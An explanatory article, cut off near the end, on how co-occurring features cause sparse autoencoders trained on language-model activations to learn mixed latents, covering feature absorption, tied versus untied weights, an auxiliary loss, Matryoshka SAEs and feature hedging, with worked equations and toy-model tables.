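# "Broken Latents": how co-occurring features spoil sparse autoencoders

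## Sparse autoencoders and the absorption problem that prompted the study

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to try to split that activity into parts that each represent one concept. In *Broken Latents*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 30 December 2024, David Chanin and Demian Till trained SAEs on artificial data built from concepts they had chosen. They found that when concepts tend to appear together, an SAE often learns mixtures of them, even with a design that had earlier seemed to fix the problem.

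### Activations, features and superposition

A language model turns each token of its input (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, which each layer of the network revises. The list at a given layer is called an activation. A list of D numbers can be treated as an arrow in a space of D dimensions, and much interpretability research assumes that concepts correspond to directions in this space, such as one for "animal" and another for "starts with S". These directions are called features. Under this assumption, an activation is roughly the sum of the features present, each multiplied by its strength.

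Single neurons, the individual numbers in the list, are a poor place to look for features, though they would be the simplest. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A possible cause is superposition, in which a network holds more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. The feature directions then cannot all be at right angles to one another, so the features interfere. The interference is tolerable as long as only a few features are active at once.

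An SAE uses that same sparsity to try to recover the features. It looks for a large set of directions such that any given activation can be rebuilt from only a few of them. Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 hidden units on a layer of 512 neurons. They proposed using SAEs to monitor a model for a particular feature and to change its behavior by changing a feature's value, among other uses. Such monitoring works only if the feature's hidden unit fires whenever the concept is present.

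### The equations, and tied and untied weights

In the notation of *Broken Latents*, an SAE computes

h = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

Here x is the activation and x̂ is its reconstruction. The vector h has one entry for each hidden unit, or latent, and the number of latents, K, is the SAE's width. The function σ is typically a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each latent has an encoder direction (a row of W_enc), which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction (a column of W_dec), which it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to how strongly it fires. The vectors b_enc and b_dec are constant offsets.

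Training minimizes the average over many activations of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and dividing it by the number of entries gives the mean squared error (MSE). The other term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' activations times a coefficient λ. It pushes most latents to zero on any one input. The average number of latents still active per input is the L0. Bricken and colleagues also fix every decoder direction at length one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking h and lengthening the decoder directions to match, without setting more latents to zero.

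This loss has no term for concepts. Researchers hope that the sparse description of the activations with the lowest loss also uses the true features, but when absorption occurs, it doesn't.

In an untied SAE, the encoder and decoder can differ. A tied SAE requires W_enc = W_decᵀ and b_enc = 0, so each latent uses the same direction for detection and reconstruction. Early interpretability work used tied SAEs, but they fell out of favor after *Towards Monosemanticity*. Bricken and colleagues found that their trained encoders were not simply the transposed decoders. When several latents had similar decoder directions, such as three for different kinds of base64 text, their encoder directions were further apart, which reduced false firing between them. Untying the weights therefore gave the SAE more capacity. Neel Nanda replicated the work on another small model and found a median cosine similarity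 of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder directions (1 would mean identical directions, 0 unrelated ones). He took this as evidence that the two serve different purposes and should stay separate. Bricken and colleagues, however, based design choices like this one on intuition and anecdotal evidence, not a rigorous comparison.

### A "starts with S" latent that misses "short"

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested SAEs on spelling because the right answer is known for every token. A language model reads whole tokens rather than individual letters, so information about a token's first letter has to be somewhere in its activations. They prompted Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with lines such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and recorded the activation at the word being spelled. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier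 that learns from correct labels, for each letter and compared it with the best-matching latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind had trained on the same model.

No SAE matched the probes, and one example shows why. In an SAE at layer 3 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a detector for "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of cases it detects, is 0.81. It fires on "snake", "soggy" and "steam", but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires on that token instead.

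Latent 1085's decoder has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, compared with 0.52 for latent 6510. But 1085 fires on "short" about five times as strongly as 6510 would, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. To test whether the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues switched latents off one at a time. Removing 1085 hurt the model's first-letter answer far more than removing any other latent. The large effect disappeared when they deleted the probe direction from 1085 before switching it off, which showed that the model was getting the first letter of "short" from the "short" latent.

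Chanin and colleagues named this feature absorption. It can occur when one feature, the child, appears only alongside another, the parent. For example, every "short" token starts with S, just as every dog is an animal. The parent's latent does not activate when the child is present, because the child's latent has absorbed the parent's direction. Someone inspecting latent 6510 on a sample of words would reasonably label it "starts with S" and never notice the exceptions. They also raise the case of a latent that seems to track deception but has similar gaps.

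Their absorption rate for a letter divides the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly. A token counts as absorbed if

- all the main latents for the letter are silent on it,
- the latent whose removal does most damage has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and
- that latent's effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0, measured on the model's output score for the correct letter relative to the others.

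Averaged over letters, the rates ranged from near zero to roughly a third across SAEs, and were higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones. The measure is deliberately strict. It misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to another token's position. The NeurIPS 2025 version of *A is for Absorption* includes checks of its findings on hundreds of SAEs.

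Others have since found the same dependence on sparsity and width. Jakub Dvořák (2026), in *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, repeated the letter test on Gemma Scope SAEs of width 16,000 at layer 12. The absorption rate fell from 0.127 at an L0 of 22 to 0.010 at an L0 of 445, and averaged 0.032. In *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, absorption scores got worse as the width of Gemma Scope SAEs rose from 16,000 latents to a million. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) reports a baseline full-absorption rate of about 0.05 for SAEs on Gemma-2-2B at layers 6 and 10. So the strict rate is a few percent on a typical SAE of moderate width, and the figure of a third comes from an extreme case.

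*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) estimates how reliably latents fire on text where they should. It reports averages of 0.92 to 0.94 for Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. This drop is consistent with absorption increasing with width, but the measure doesn't isolate absorption, and latents can fail to fire for other reasons. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) also finds that the absorption rate grows with width and sparsity, but its ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50 have no latent for the letter being tested. Their best-matching latents fire on only 9 to 70% of the letter's tokens, and no other latent absorbs the rest.

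The way to measure absorption is less settled outside spelling. *SAEBench* uses a projection variant that skips the switching-off step and measures only how much of the probe direction each latent contributes. Dvořák applied both versions to the property "is capitalized". The projection version flagged 12% of candidate tokens, against 3% for a random direction. The original version, which switches latents off to test whether the model uses them, flagged none of 727 candidates on Gemma-2-2B and none of 273 on the larger Gemma-2-9B. These results cover one property in one model family, and the 12% is only marginally above chance, so they reveal little about how common absorption is elsewhere. They do suggest that a projection score alone is weak evidence that the model depends on the absorbing latent.

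### The toy model of October 2024

Chanin and colleagues suspected that co-occurrence and the sparsity penalty together caused absorption, but they had no list of a language model's true features to check against. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a follow-up post from October 2024, therefore uses synthetic data with four known features. These are unit vectors in 50 dimensions, all at right angles to each other, so there is no superposition. Feature 0 is present in 25% of the samples and each of the other three in 5%. Every feature has strength 1 when present, and each sample is the sum of its features. An untied SAE with four latents was trained on 100 million samples.

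With independent features, the SAE recovered all four exactly. The experimenters then changed one thing: feature 1 could appear only in samples that also contained feature 0. Its overall rate stayed at 5%, so it accompanied a fifth of feature 0's appearances. Features 2 and 3 came out clean as before. The latents for the parent (feature 0) and the child (feature 1) came out like this:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
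|---|---|---|
| Parent's | feature 0 minus feature 1 | feature 0 |
| Child's | feature 1 | feature 0 plus feature 1 |

"Starts with S" and "short" follow this pattern. The parent's latent fires when feature 0 is present by itself. When both features are present, the negative part of that latent's encoder cancels the positive part, so it doesn't fire, and the child's latent adds both features' directions to the reconstruction.

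The L1 penalty explains why training leads to absorption. Let p be the parent direction and c the child direction. With one clean latent for each, the input p + c has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A merged latent has the unit-length decoder direction (p + c)/√2 and reconstructs p + c exactly by firing at √2 ≈ 1.41, which is also its penalty. The trained SAE's merged latent fired at 1.42. Both solutions reconstruct the input perfectly, so only the penalty favors one over the other. Averaged over all samples, the pair's penalty is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 with clean latents and about 0.27 with absorption, a tenth less.

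Training can also reach this solution by small steps. A proof in the appendix to *A is for Absorption* introduces a dial δ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The parent's latent has encoder p − δc and decoder p; the child's has encoder c and decoder c + δp. On the input p + c the parent's latent fires at 1 − δ and the child's at 1, and the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

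whatever δ is. The L1 cost is 2 − δ, so every increase in δ lowers the loss. The proof lets the decoder grow longer than one, which is why its cost falls all the way to 1. With decoders of length one the cost is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which also falls steadily, from 2 to √2.

Real features vary in strength, which makes absorption partial. When the experimenters let feature 0's strength vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the merged latent could no longer represent both features in the right proportions by itself, so the parent's latent fired weakly as a correction. It fired at 0.20 when both features had strength 1, and not at all when feature 0 dropped to 0.75. Absorption also occurs without a strict parent-child relation. When the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time, a small L1 coefficient reduced the parent's latent to 0.61 on inputs containing both features, and a coefficient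 four times larger stopped it from firing on those inputs.

### Why tied weights looked like the cure

Absorption requires the parent latent's encoder and decoder to differ. For the latent to stay inactive on p + c, its encoder must have a negative component along c. Its decoder must not have one, or the latent would subtract c whenever the parent appeared alone. Tying the encoder and decoder weights therefore prevents absorption. In the toy model, a tied SAE recovered all four true features despite the co-occurrence. It also recovered the true features when ten were squeezed into nine dimensions, although the reconstruction error was then no longer zero.

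This complicated the case for untied weights, because absorption would also produce the gap between encoder and decoder that Bricken and colleagues had interpreted as added capacity. In the comments under *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, one reader agreed that untied weights are a "weird hack" but said that SAEs on real models become much less sparse without them, and that the latents learned with them are mostly interpretable and useful. Another warned that toy models may be too simple and symmetrical to show the benefits of untied weights.

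Tying also leaves some mixtures possible. For a parent feature p and a child feature c, two tied latents could have the directions (p + c)/√2 and (p − c)/√2. On p alone, both fire at 0.71 and together rebuild p exactly. On p + c, only the sum latent fires, at 1.41. The L1 penalty is therefore 1.41 for either input, while the true features give 1 for p alone and 2 for p + c. At the toy model's firing rates, the true features have the lower average penalty, 0.30 per sample against 0.35. The mixture has the lower penalty once the child accompanies more than about 41% of the parent's appearances, so the tied SAE's success depended partly on the firing rates in the experiment.

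Chanin and Till then trained tied SAEs on a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, to see whether absorption had gone. They replaced ReLU with JumpReLU, which outputs zero until the input passes a threshold. *Broken Latents* reports that they could still detect problematic patterns in the latents. Their toy SAE had four latents for four true features, but nobody can arrange that match for a language model, because its number of features is unknown. So they went back to toy data to see what happens when the numbers of latents and features differ.

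## Too many latents, too few latents, and an attempted repair

### Eight latents for four features

When an SAE has more latents than features, ideally each feature gets one latent and the spare latents are "dead", meaning they never fire. In *Broken Latents*, Chanin and Till tested this case with four features of strength 1, at right angles to one another in 20 dimensions. Each feature appeared in 20% of samples, independently of the others.

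An untied SAE with eight latents did not reach the ideal. It learned a latent for each feature, but only two of the four spare latents died. Of the other two, one became a duplicate and one learned the sum of features 0 and 1. When those two features appeared together, only the combined latent fired. This lowers the L1 penalty, as absorption does. Although features 0 and 1 are independent, they coincide in 4% of samples, so with decoder directions of length one the combined latent lowers the average penalty slightly, from 0.80 to about 0.78.

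Till (2024) had predicted such latents ten months earlier in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, using the example of an SAE with three latents for two common features and a rare one. If the common features often appear together, the SAE may do best by using its third latent for their combination and ignoring the rare feature, because the gain in sparsity outweighs the extra reconstruction error. Till applied this idea to SAEs trained by Bricken and colleagues, which had separate latents for "the" in mathematical prose and "the" in physics writing, and still narrower ones at larger widths. Bricken and colleagues suspected that the model's true features were at least that specific. Till suggested that the model might instead have one feature for "the" and others for the subject, which the SAE was merging into single latents.

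Merged latents are hard to spot because they can have clear meanings. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* uses the example of "red triangle", a single understandable concept that can still be broken down into "red" and "triangle".

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tested Till's prediction on data of this type. Each data point combined one of two features from one set with one of two from another, like a color and a shape. A small network compressed the data to two dimensions, and SAEs trained on the compressed data mostly learned the pairs. Changing the learning rate and the L1 coefficient over two orders of magnitude did not reliably prevent this. Some SAEs still learned pairs when 75% of the data points contained only one feature.

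A commenter objected that the compressed data points contained no information about which four directions the experimenters had started from. The SAE had found four other directions that described the points equally well, and the commenter considered this a success. The objection is weaker against the eight-latent experiment, where each feature appeared alone in about 10% of samples and the SAE learned the combined latent in addition to the correct ones.

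Adding still more latents doesn't remove the problem. Another commenter, under Till's post, pointed out that an infinitely wide SAE could have a latent for every possible input, making reconstruction and sparsity perfect while discarding all the structure in the data. Till doubted that sparsity would be perfect, since latents for similar inputs would fire too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a finite example. On one toy distribution, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower sum of error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two, for every penalty weight up to about 7.

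The tied SAE did much better. With eight latents, it learned the four features exactly and the other four latents died. The result was the same when Chanin and Till made feature 0 the parent of features 1 and 2. A tied SAE gains little from adding a combined latent because it cannot turn off the separate ones. If it had latents for features 0 and 1 and a third pointing halfway between them, all three would fire on an input with both features, and the reconstruction would be twice as large as the input. On feature 0 alone, the combined latent would fire at 0.71 and wrongly add some of feature 1.

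Chanin and Till thought an SAE with too many latents was unlikely for a large language model, though possible for a small model that plays a game such as chess. They considered it almost certain that an SAE for a language model would have too few latents.

### Five latents for twenty features

An SAE with too few latents cannot represent every feature. The next experiment used 20 features at right angles to one another in 50 dimensions and an SAE with five latents. Feature strength fell from 20 for feature 0 to 1 for feature 19, while each feature's probability of appearing rose linearly to 0.3.

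Leaving out a feature costs, on average, its probability times its strength squared. If feature 0 has a probability of 0.015 (the post gives only the upper end of the range), the costs are:

| Feature | Probability | Strength | Average squared error if left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 | 20 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 17 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 0.075 | 16 | 19.2 |
| 5 | 0.090 | 15 | 20.3 |
| 6 | 0.105 | 14 | 20.6 |
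| 7 | 0.120 | 13 | 20.3 |
| 8 | 0.135 | 12 | 19.4 |
| 9 | 0.150 | 11 | 18.2 |
| 12 | 0.195 | 8 | 12.5 |
| 19 | 0.300 | 1 | 0.3 |

Omitting features 4 to 8 increases the loss more than omitting any other five. When the features were independent, both a tied and an untied SAE learned exactly those five, with a clean latent for each.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) derives a general version of this rule. The expected loss splits into one term per feature, weighted by the feature's probability, if the features are at right angles and each latent responds to only one of them. The second condition fails when features co-occur, because a latent that responds to two features can then give a lower loss.

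Chanin and Till next made feature 12 appear whenever feature 5 or 7 did, so that 12 was the parent and 5 and 7 were its children. Feature 12 doesn't warrant its own latent, yet the tied SAE's latents for features 5 and 7 each picked up part of it, along with a small negative component of the other child.

Some illustrative numbers show why. Suppose the two latents have these directions, both of length one:

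- feature-5 latent: 0.9 × feature 5 − 0.1 × feature 7 + 0.42 × feature 12
- feature-7 latent: 0.9 × feature 7 − 0.1 × feature 5 + 0.42 × feature 12

Ignoring the constant offset and all other features, the four possible inputs that contain feature 12 give:

| Features present | Feature-7 latent fires at | Squared error, clean latents | Squared error, mixed latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.4 | 64 | 41 |
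| 5 and 12 | 1.9 | 64 | under 0.01 |
| 7 and 12 | 15.1 | 64 | 0.8 |
| 5, 7 and 12 | 13.6 | 64 | 30 |

Clean latents always miss feature 12 entirely, which gives a squared error of 8² = 64. The positive component of feature 12 lets the SAE reconstruct a child and its parent together with almost no error. But when both children are present, each latent adds its own share of feature 12, and the reconstruction would contain too much of it without a correction. Chanin and Till suggest that the negative components likely provide this correction.

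The mixture has a lower error on each of these inputs, but a higher L1 penalty. When only feature 12 is active, the clean latents don't fire at all, while the two mixed ones fire at 3.4 each. So the SAE learns the mixture because it reduces the reconstruction error, whereas absorption in an untied SAE happens because it reduces the sparsity penalty. Chanin and Till were unsure whether to call the result absorption, and they use "broken latent" for any such mixture.

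### Why making latents orthogonal doesn't help

In February 2024, Till proposed penalizing latents for having similar directions, with a penalty equal to the sum of the absolute cosine similarities between all pairs of decoder directions. This penalty cannot repair the mixed latents here, because they are already orthogonal (at right angles) to each other. In the example above, the shared component of feature 12 contributes 0.18 to the dot product of the two directions, and the negative components contribute −0.09 each, for a total of zero.

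A tied SAE pushes its latents toward orthogonality without any extra penalty. When the directions of two latents overlap, each latent fires on the other's feature, and only making the directions orthogonal stops this. An untied SAE can instead adjust its encoder and leave the decoder directions overlapping. Chanin and Till think this bias toward orthogonality is why tied SAEs cope better with co-occurrence. But many sets of orthogonal directions can describe the same inputs, and only one of them matches the true features.

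Anders and colleagues had already encountered this when they tried Till's penalty. Their SAEs learned four directions that were as far apart as four directions in a plane can be, but were rotated relative to the original features. Rotating all four together does not change the penalty. When the penalty used absolute values, some SAEs got worse because two latents collapsed onto the same direction, and moving one of them to a useful position would first have raised the penalty.

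The penalty may still help untied SAEs on language models, whose decoder directions are often far from orthogonal. One commenter on Till's post found that the latents of an SAE on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, were much more similar to one another than random directions would be. Another trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on a one-layer model and found that an orthogonality penalty lowered the reconstruction score only from 0.846 to 0.828, at nearly the same L0.

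*C²R* (2026) later pursued the idea. It measures how far latents are mixtures by averaging each latent's highest cosine similarity with any other latent. Its training method lowered both this score and absorption on Gemma-2-2B, and did slightly better on the similarity score than OrtSAE, which explicitly penalizes non-orthogonal latents. Reducing overlap therefore seems to help in ordinary SAEs. But the score can miss mixtures, since the broken latents in the five-latent experiment would score exactly zero.

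### Several peaks in the activations

The mixture shows up in the activations, even though the directions look fine. Chanin and Till plotted a histogram of how strongly each latent fired. The histograms for the three clean latents each had a single peak, as expected when a feature always has the same strength. Those for the two broken latents each had four peaks.

The table of illustrative inputs explains all four. The feature-7 latent fires strongly (15.1 or 13.6) when feature 7 is present, and weakly (3.4 or 1.9) when feature 12 appears without it. The lower value in each pair occurs when feature 5 is also present, because the latent has a negative component for that feature.

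This is useful because activations are easy to collect for any SAE. If the highest peak comes from the feature the latent should represent, the lower peaks come from inputs on which the latent should not fire.

### The auxiliary loss

Chanin and Till turned this into an extra training term. For each latent j they kept a running estimate of its maximum activation over the past 50 batches and set a threshold τⱼ at 0.7 times that maximum. The added loss is

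L_aux = (λ_aux / BK) Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(xᵢ − b, Wⱼ)², summed only over cases where hᵢⱼ ≤ τⱼ

Here B is the number of samples in the batch, K is the number of latents, xᵢ is an input, b is the SAE's offset, Wⱼ is the latent's direction and hᵢⱼ is its activation. The term penalizes overlap between a latent and an input on which that latent fires weakly or not at all. Because the cosine is squared, the term penalizes negative and positive overlap equally.

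They set the coefficient λ_aux to 10,000. In the illustrative example, an input with only feature 12 has a squared cosine of 0.18 with the feature-7 latent. That adds 10,000 × 0.18 / 5 = 360 to the loss, far more than the 23 by which the two mixed latents together reduce the squared error. The penalty therefore forces the feature 12 component out of the latent, which makes its negative component of feature 5 unnecessary too.

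The threshold only makes sense once a latent has roughly settled on a feature, so the first 50 million of the 150 million training samples used the ordinary loss, without the extra term. The threshold and the coefficient then rose linearly to their full values over the next 50 million samples and stayed there for the last 50 million.

With feature 12 as the parent, the new training recovered features 4 to 8 exactly. It worked with an ordinary ReLU, though a JumpReLU at the same threshold could improve performance.

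The result was less satisfactory when the parent was feature 6, the feature whose omission adds the most error. In the ordinary tied SAE, features 5, 6 and 7 shared only two latents. This freed a latent for feature 3, which had narrowly missed getting one before. Sharing is efficient here because the combinations 5 + 6 and 6 + 7 lie in a single plane, and two latents can reconstruct everything in a plane. Even when feature 6 fires alone, two such latents could cut the squared error from 196 to about 65.

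Under the new training, the SAE learned clean latents for features 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8, but none for feature 6, the most valuable feature. Chanin and Till suspect that the extra loss made it hard for the latent on feature 3 to move to feature 6. Every latent in this SAE matches a true feature, so inspecting them one at a time would not reveal that feature 6 is missing.

They then repeated the test with mild superposition, placing the 20 features in 19 dimensions so that any two had a cosine similarity of about ±0.05. The ordinary tied SAE tracked features 3, 4 and 8 clearly and mixed 5, 6 and 7. The new training again gave clean latents for all of these except feature 6. But having only one more feature than dimensions is much milder than the crowding that researchers assume in language models.

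### Language models and the ambiguity of weak activations

Chanin and Till could not get the method to work well on SAEs trained on language models. They suspected that the activation peaks overlap there, or that each latent mixes too many features, so that no threshold separates the wanted activations from the rest. It is also uncertain whether a latent's highest peak belongs to its main feature. They suggested modeling the peaks more carefully, for instance by clustering or fitting a mixture of bell curves.

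The discussion under the post raised a harder problem, that weak activations can be meaningful. A low value might represent a model's uncertainty about whether a concept applies. An input with a feature at half strength still points in exactly that feature's direction, so its cosine with a correct latent is 1 and the auxiliary loss would penalize the latent as heavily as possible. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* describes another case, in which a small transformer trained to copy pairs of inputs represented their order by the relative strengths of features. SAEs trained on that transformer learned latents whose exact values corresponded to different orders.

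Circular features also cause trouble. GPT-2 small represents the days of the week roughly as points on a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced, neighbors are about 51° apart, and a latent pointing at Monday fires on Tuesday and Sunday at 0.62 of its full strength. These activations form a second peak even though no parent or child is involved. They also fall below the 0.7 threshold, so the auxiliary loss would push the Monday latent to be orthogonal to the other days, which is impossible within the plane of the circle. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds that three common types of SAE cover a circle with latents that each respond to a limited stretch of it. It proposes using groups of latents that fire together instead.

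Much of this discussion was with Matthew Clarke, who had studied latents that fire together in SAEs on real models, GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. *Compositionality and Ambiguity* (Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, 2024) appeared ten days before *Broken Latents*. In a talk on the work, *Features that Fire Together Wire Together* (2024), Clarke reported that even in large SAEs, latents co-occur more often than they would by chance. Groups of them jointly describe things such as the day of the week or the position within a web address.

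One group closely resembles the toy experiments. Clarke wrote under the post that its child latents stand for individual weekdays, and that an apparent parent latent indicates whether the token begins with a space. When the parent and a child fire together, each is about half as strong as the child is when it fires alone. Clarke proposed looking for pairs of latents whose strengths are linked in this way, and for separate peaks in the strengths of a single latent. But nobody knows the true features behind the weekday latents, so the resemblance doesn't show that they are broken.

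Clarke also hoped that the graph of which latents fire together could distinguish types of co-occurrence. The graph often had a hub with spokes when latents combined to express a compound meaning, whereas nearly every latent in a group was connected to every other when they reflected ambiguity in the text. A group for positions in a web address did not fit this pattern, and Clarke regarded the link between structure and function as unsettled. Latents may also fire together because their topics appear together. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, built a similar graph from a biology textbook and recovered much of the book's division into chapters.

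It is also unclear how much this co-occurrence matters for interpretation. Clarke concluded in a talk that only some of the groups make sense one latent at a time, while Clarke's summary of the GPT-2 small results says that the latents can still largely be interpreted individually. Both report that the groups become rarer in wider SAEs, which Clarke attributed to latents splitting into more specific ones.

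Rarer co-firing doesn't necessarily mean cleaner latents, though. The *Broken Latents* side pointed out in reply to Clarke that absorption, which increases with width, hides co-occurrence in an untied SAE. Co-occurrence is harder to hide in a tied SAE, and Clarke agreed that training both types on the same model might help identify features that really do occur together.

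## The single-latent case, Matryoshka autoencoders and feature hedging

### One latent for a parent and its children

The five-latent SAE had to represent children as well as their parent. An SAE with only one latent might simply learn the parent, since no child latents would interfere. Chanin and Till tested this in *Broken Latents* with four features of strength 1. Feature 0, the parent, appeared in 30% of samples. Features 1 and 2, its children, each appeared in 40% of the samples that contained feature 0 and in no others. Feature 3 appeared in 20% of samples, independently of the rest.

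The single latent of an untied SAE pointed mainly along feature 0 but also had components along both child features. It had no component along feature 3. Its encoder and decoder directions were nearly identical, so this was not absorption, which requires them to differ. A tied SAE learned almost the same mixture, as expected, because the untied encoder and decoder already nearly matched.

This result matters most for Matryoshka SAEs, a design whose main argument assumes that a narrow SAE learns clean parents.

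### Matryoshka SAEs

The name comes from Russian nesting dolls. Two groups developed the idea independently and published it within about a week of each other in December 2024: Nabeshima (2024), in *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, and Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*. A Matryoshka SAE puts its latents in a fixed order and has to reconstruct each input several times, using only the first m₁ latents, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full width. The reconstruction part of the loss is the sum

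Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents.

Suppose that the "starts with S" latent is in the first level and the "short" latent is in a later one. The first level has to reconstruct the token "short" without the "short" latent. If the "starts with S" latent did not activate on that token, the first level's error would rise, so training discourages this failure to activate.

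This works well against absorption. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with five nested levels, from 2,048 to 65,536 latents, on Gemma-2-2B. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a comparable SAE without nesting. Both figures use SAEBench's version of the measure, which is less strict than the original. The nested SAE took about 50% longer to train and explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70% instead of 72%).

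But even in Nabeshima's toy model, the parents' latents had small positive components of their children, and the children's latents had small negative components of one another. A reader asked in the comments whether this mixing arose because the training method drew the sizes of the levels at random for each batch. The mixing remained when every batch included every possible size, so the random draws were not the cause.

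One commenter suggested that the squared error was responsible. When a child is present but its latent lies outside the level, that level misses the child completely. The parent's latent can reduce this large error by including a little of each child. In the wider levels, each child's latent then has to cancel the parts of its siblings that the parent's latent adds by mistake, which explains the negative components. The single-latent test first appeared in this discussion, to check whether a narrow SAE would mix the features without nesting, and it did.

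Nesting also depends on the parent getting an earlier latent than the child. A commenter gave an example in which the SAE would probably learn the child first and merge the parent into it. Leaving out a parent with probability 0.3 and strength 2 adds 0.3 × 2² = 1.2 to the average squared error, while leaving out a child with probability 0.15 and strength 10 adds 0.15 × 10² = 15.

Another participant questioned whether the mixing was a fault. If the children never appear together, the parent appears either alone, with one child, or with the other. These three kinds of input point in similar directions, and a latent that means "one of these three is present" would naturally lie somewhere between them. The reply was that an SAE should at least find the true features in a toy model where they are known and don't overlap, because otherwise there would be little reason to trust it on a language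 model.

### Why squared error favors a mixture

The simplest case has one parent p, one child c and one tied latent. Suppose the latent has length one and lies at angle θ from the parent, toward the child, so its direction is cos θ · p + sin θ · c. Let p_alone be the probability that the parent appears alone, and p_both the probability that it appears with the child. The following calculation leaves out the SAE's constant offsets.

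- On p, the latent fires at cos θ and the squared error is sin²θ.
- On p + c, it fires at cos θ + sin θ and the squared error is 2 − (cos θ + sin θ)², which equals 1 − sin 2θ.

The average error is therefore

p_alone sin²θ + p_both (1 − sin 2θ)

and it is lowest when

tan 2θ = 2 p_both / p_alone

When the angle θ is small, tilting the latent toward the child raises the error on p in proportion to θ², but lowers the error on p + c in proportion to θ. A small enough tilt therefore always lowers the overall error, however rare the child is, so the latent is clean only if p_both is zero.

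In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained a single-latent SAE on this kind of data. The parent appeared in 25% of samples and the child in a fifth of those, so p_alone was 0.20 and p_both was 0.05. The formula gives tan θ ≈ 0.24, so the latent should contain about 0.24 times as much of the child as of the parent. The ratio in the trained SAE was about a quarter in both the encoder and the decoder. By the formula, the mixture reduces the average squared error from 0.050 to 0.038.

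When Chanin and colleagues first described the effect in March 2025, they gave the solution as a quadratic equation:

p_alone α² + (2 p_both − p_alone) α − p_both = 0

This is the same condition if α is the parent's weight in a mixture αp + (1 − α)c.

The size of the effect depends on how often the child accompanies the parent:

| Share of the parent's appearances that include the child | Child's weight relative to the parent's (tan θ) |
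|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.62 |
| 75% | 0.85 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

Chanin and Till's test was fairly severe. If the calculation is extended to two children that each accompany the parent 40% of the time, independently of each other, each child's weight is nearly half the parent's. *Broken Latents* acknowledges that the problem would probably be milder if parents appear alone much more often than with any given child, and that this may be the case in language models.

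The mixture can be mild even if the parent never appears alone, as long as it has many children. Suppose there are 100 equally common children, each as strong as the parent, and exactly one is present at any time. The best single latent then weights each child only 0.01 times as much as the parent, and its cosine similarity with the parent is 0.995. A few frequent or very strong children would make the mixture worse. Nobody knows how often a language model's features occur together or how strong they are, so the toy results show that mixing should occur but not how large it is in practice.

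### Hedging and absorption

Chanin and colleagues named the effect feature hedging. It occurs when an SAE has a latent for one feature but no room for a correlated one. The latent then includes part of the missing feature, because this lowers the reconstruction error. The same parent and child features can produce hedging if the SAE has one latent for the pair, or absorption if it has two.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
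|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty | Reconstruction error |
| Which features have latents | Both | Only one |
| Encoder and decoder | Affected differently | Affected in roughly the same way |
| Relation between the features | Parent and child, or close to it | Any correlation, positive or negative |
| Effect of making the SAE wider | Worse | Better |

The last row poses a practical problem, because choosing a narrower SAE to reduce absorption increases hedging.

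Chanin and colleagues tested how much correlation hedging requires by varying the relation between two features, f₁ and f₂, in an SAE with a single latent. When the features were independent, the latent represented f₁ cleanly, but the SAE's constant offset included f₂ at a strength of 0.2, the probability that f₂ is active. This offset reduces f₂'s contribution to the average squared error from 0.20 to 0.16.

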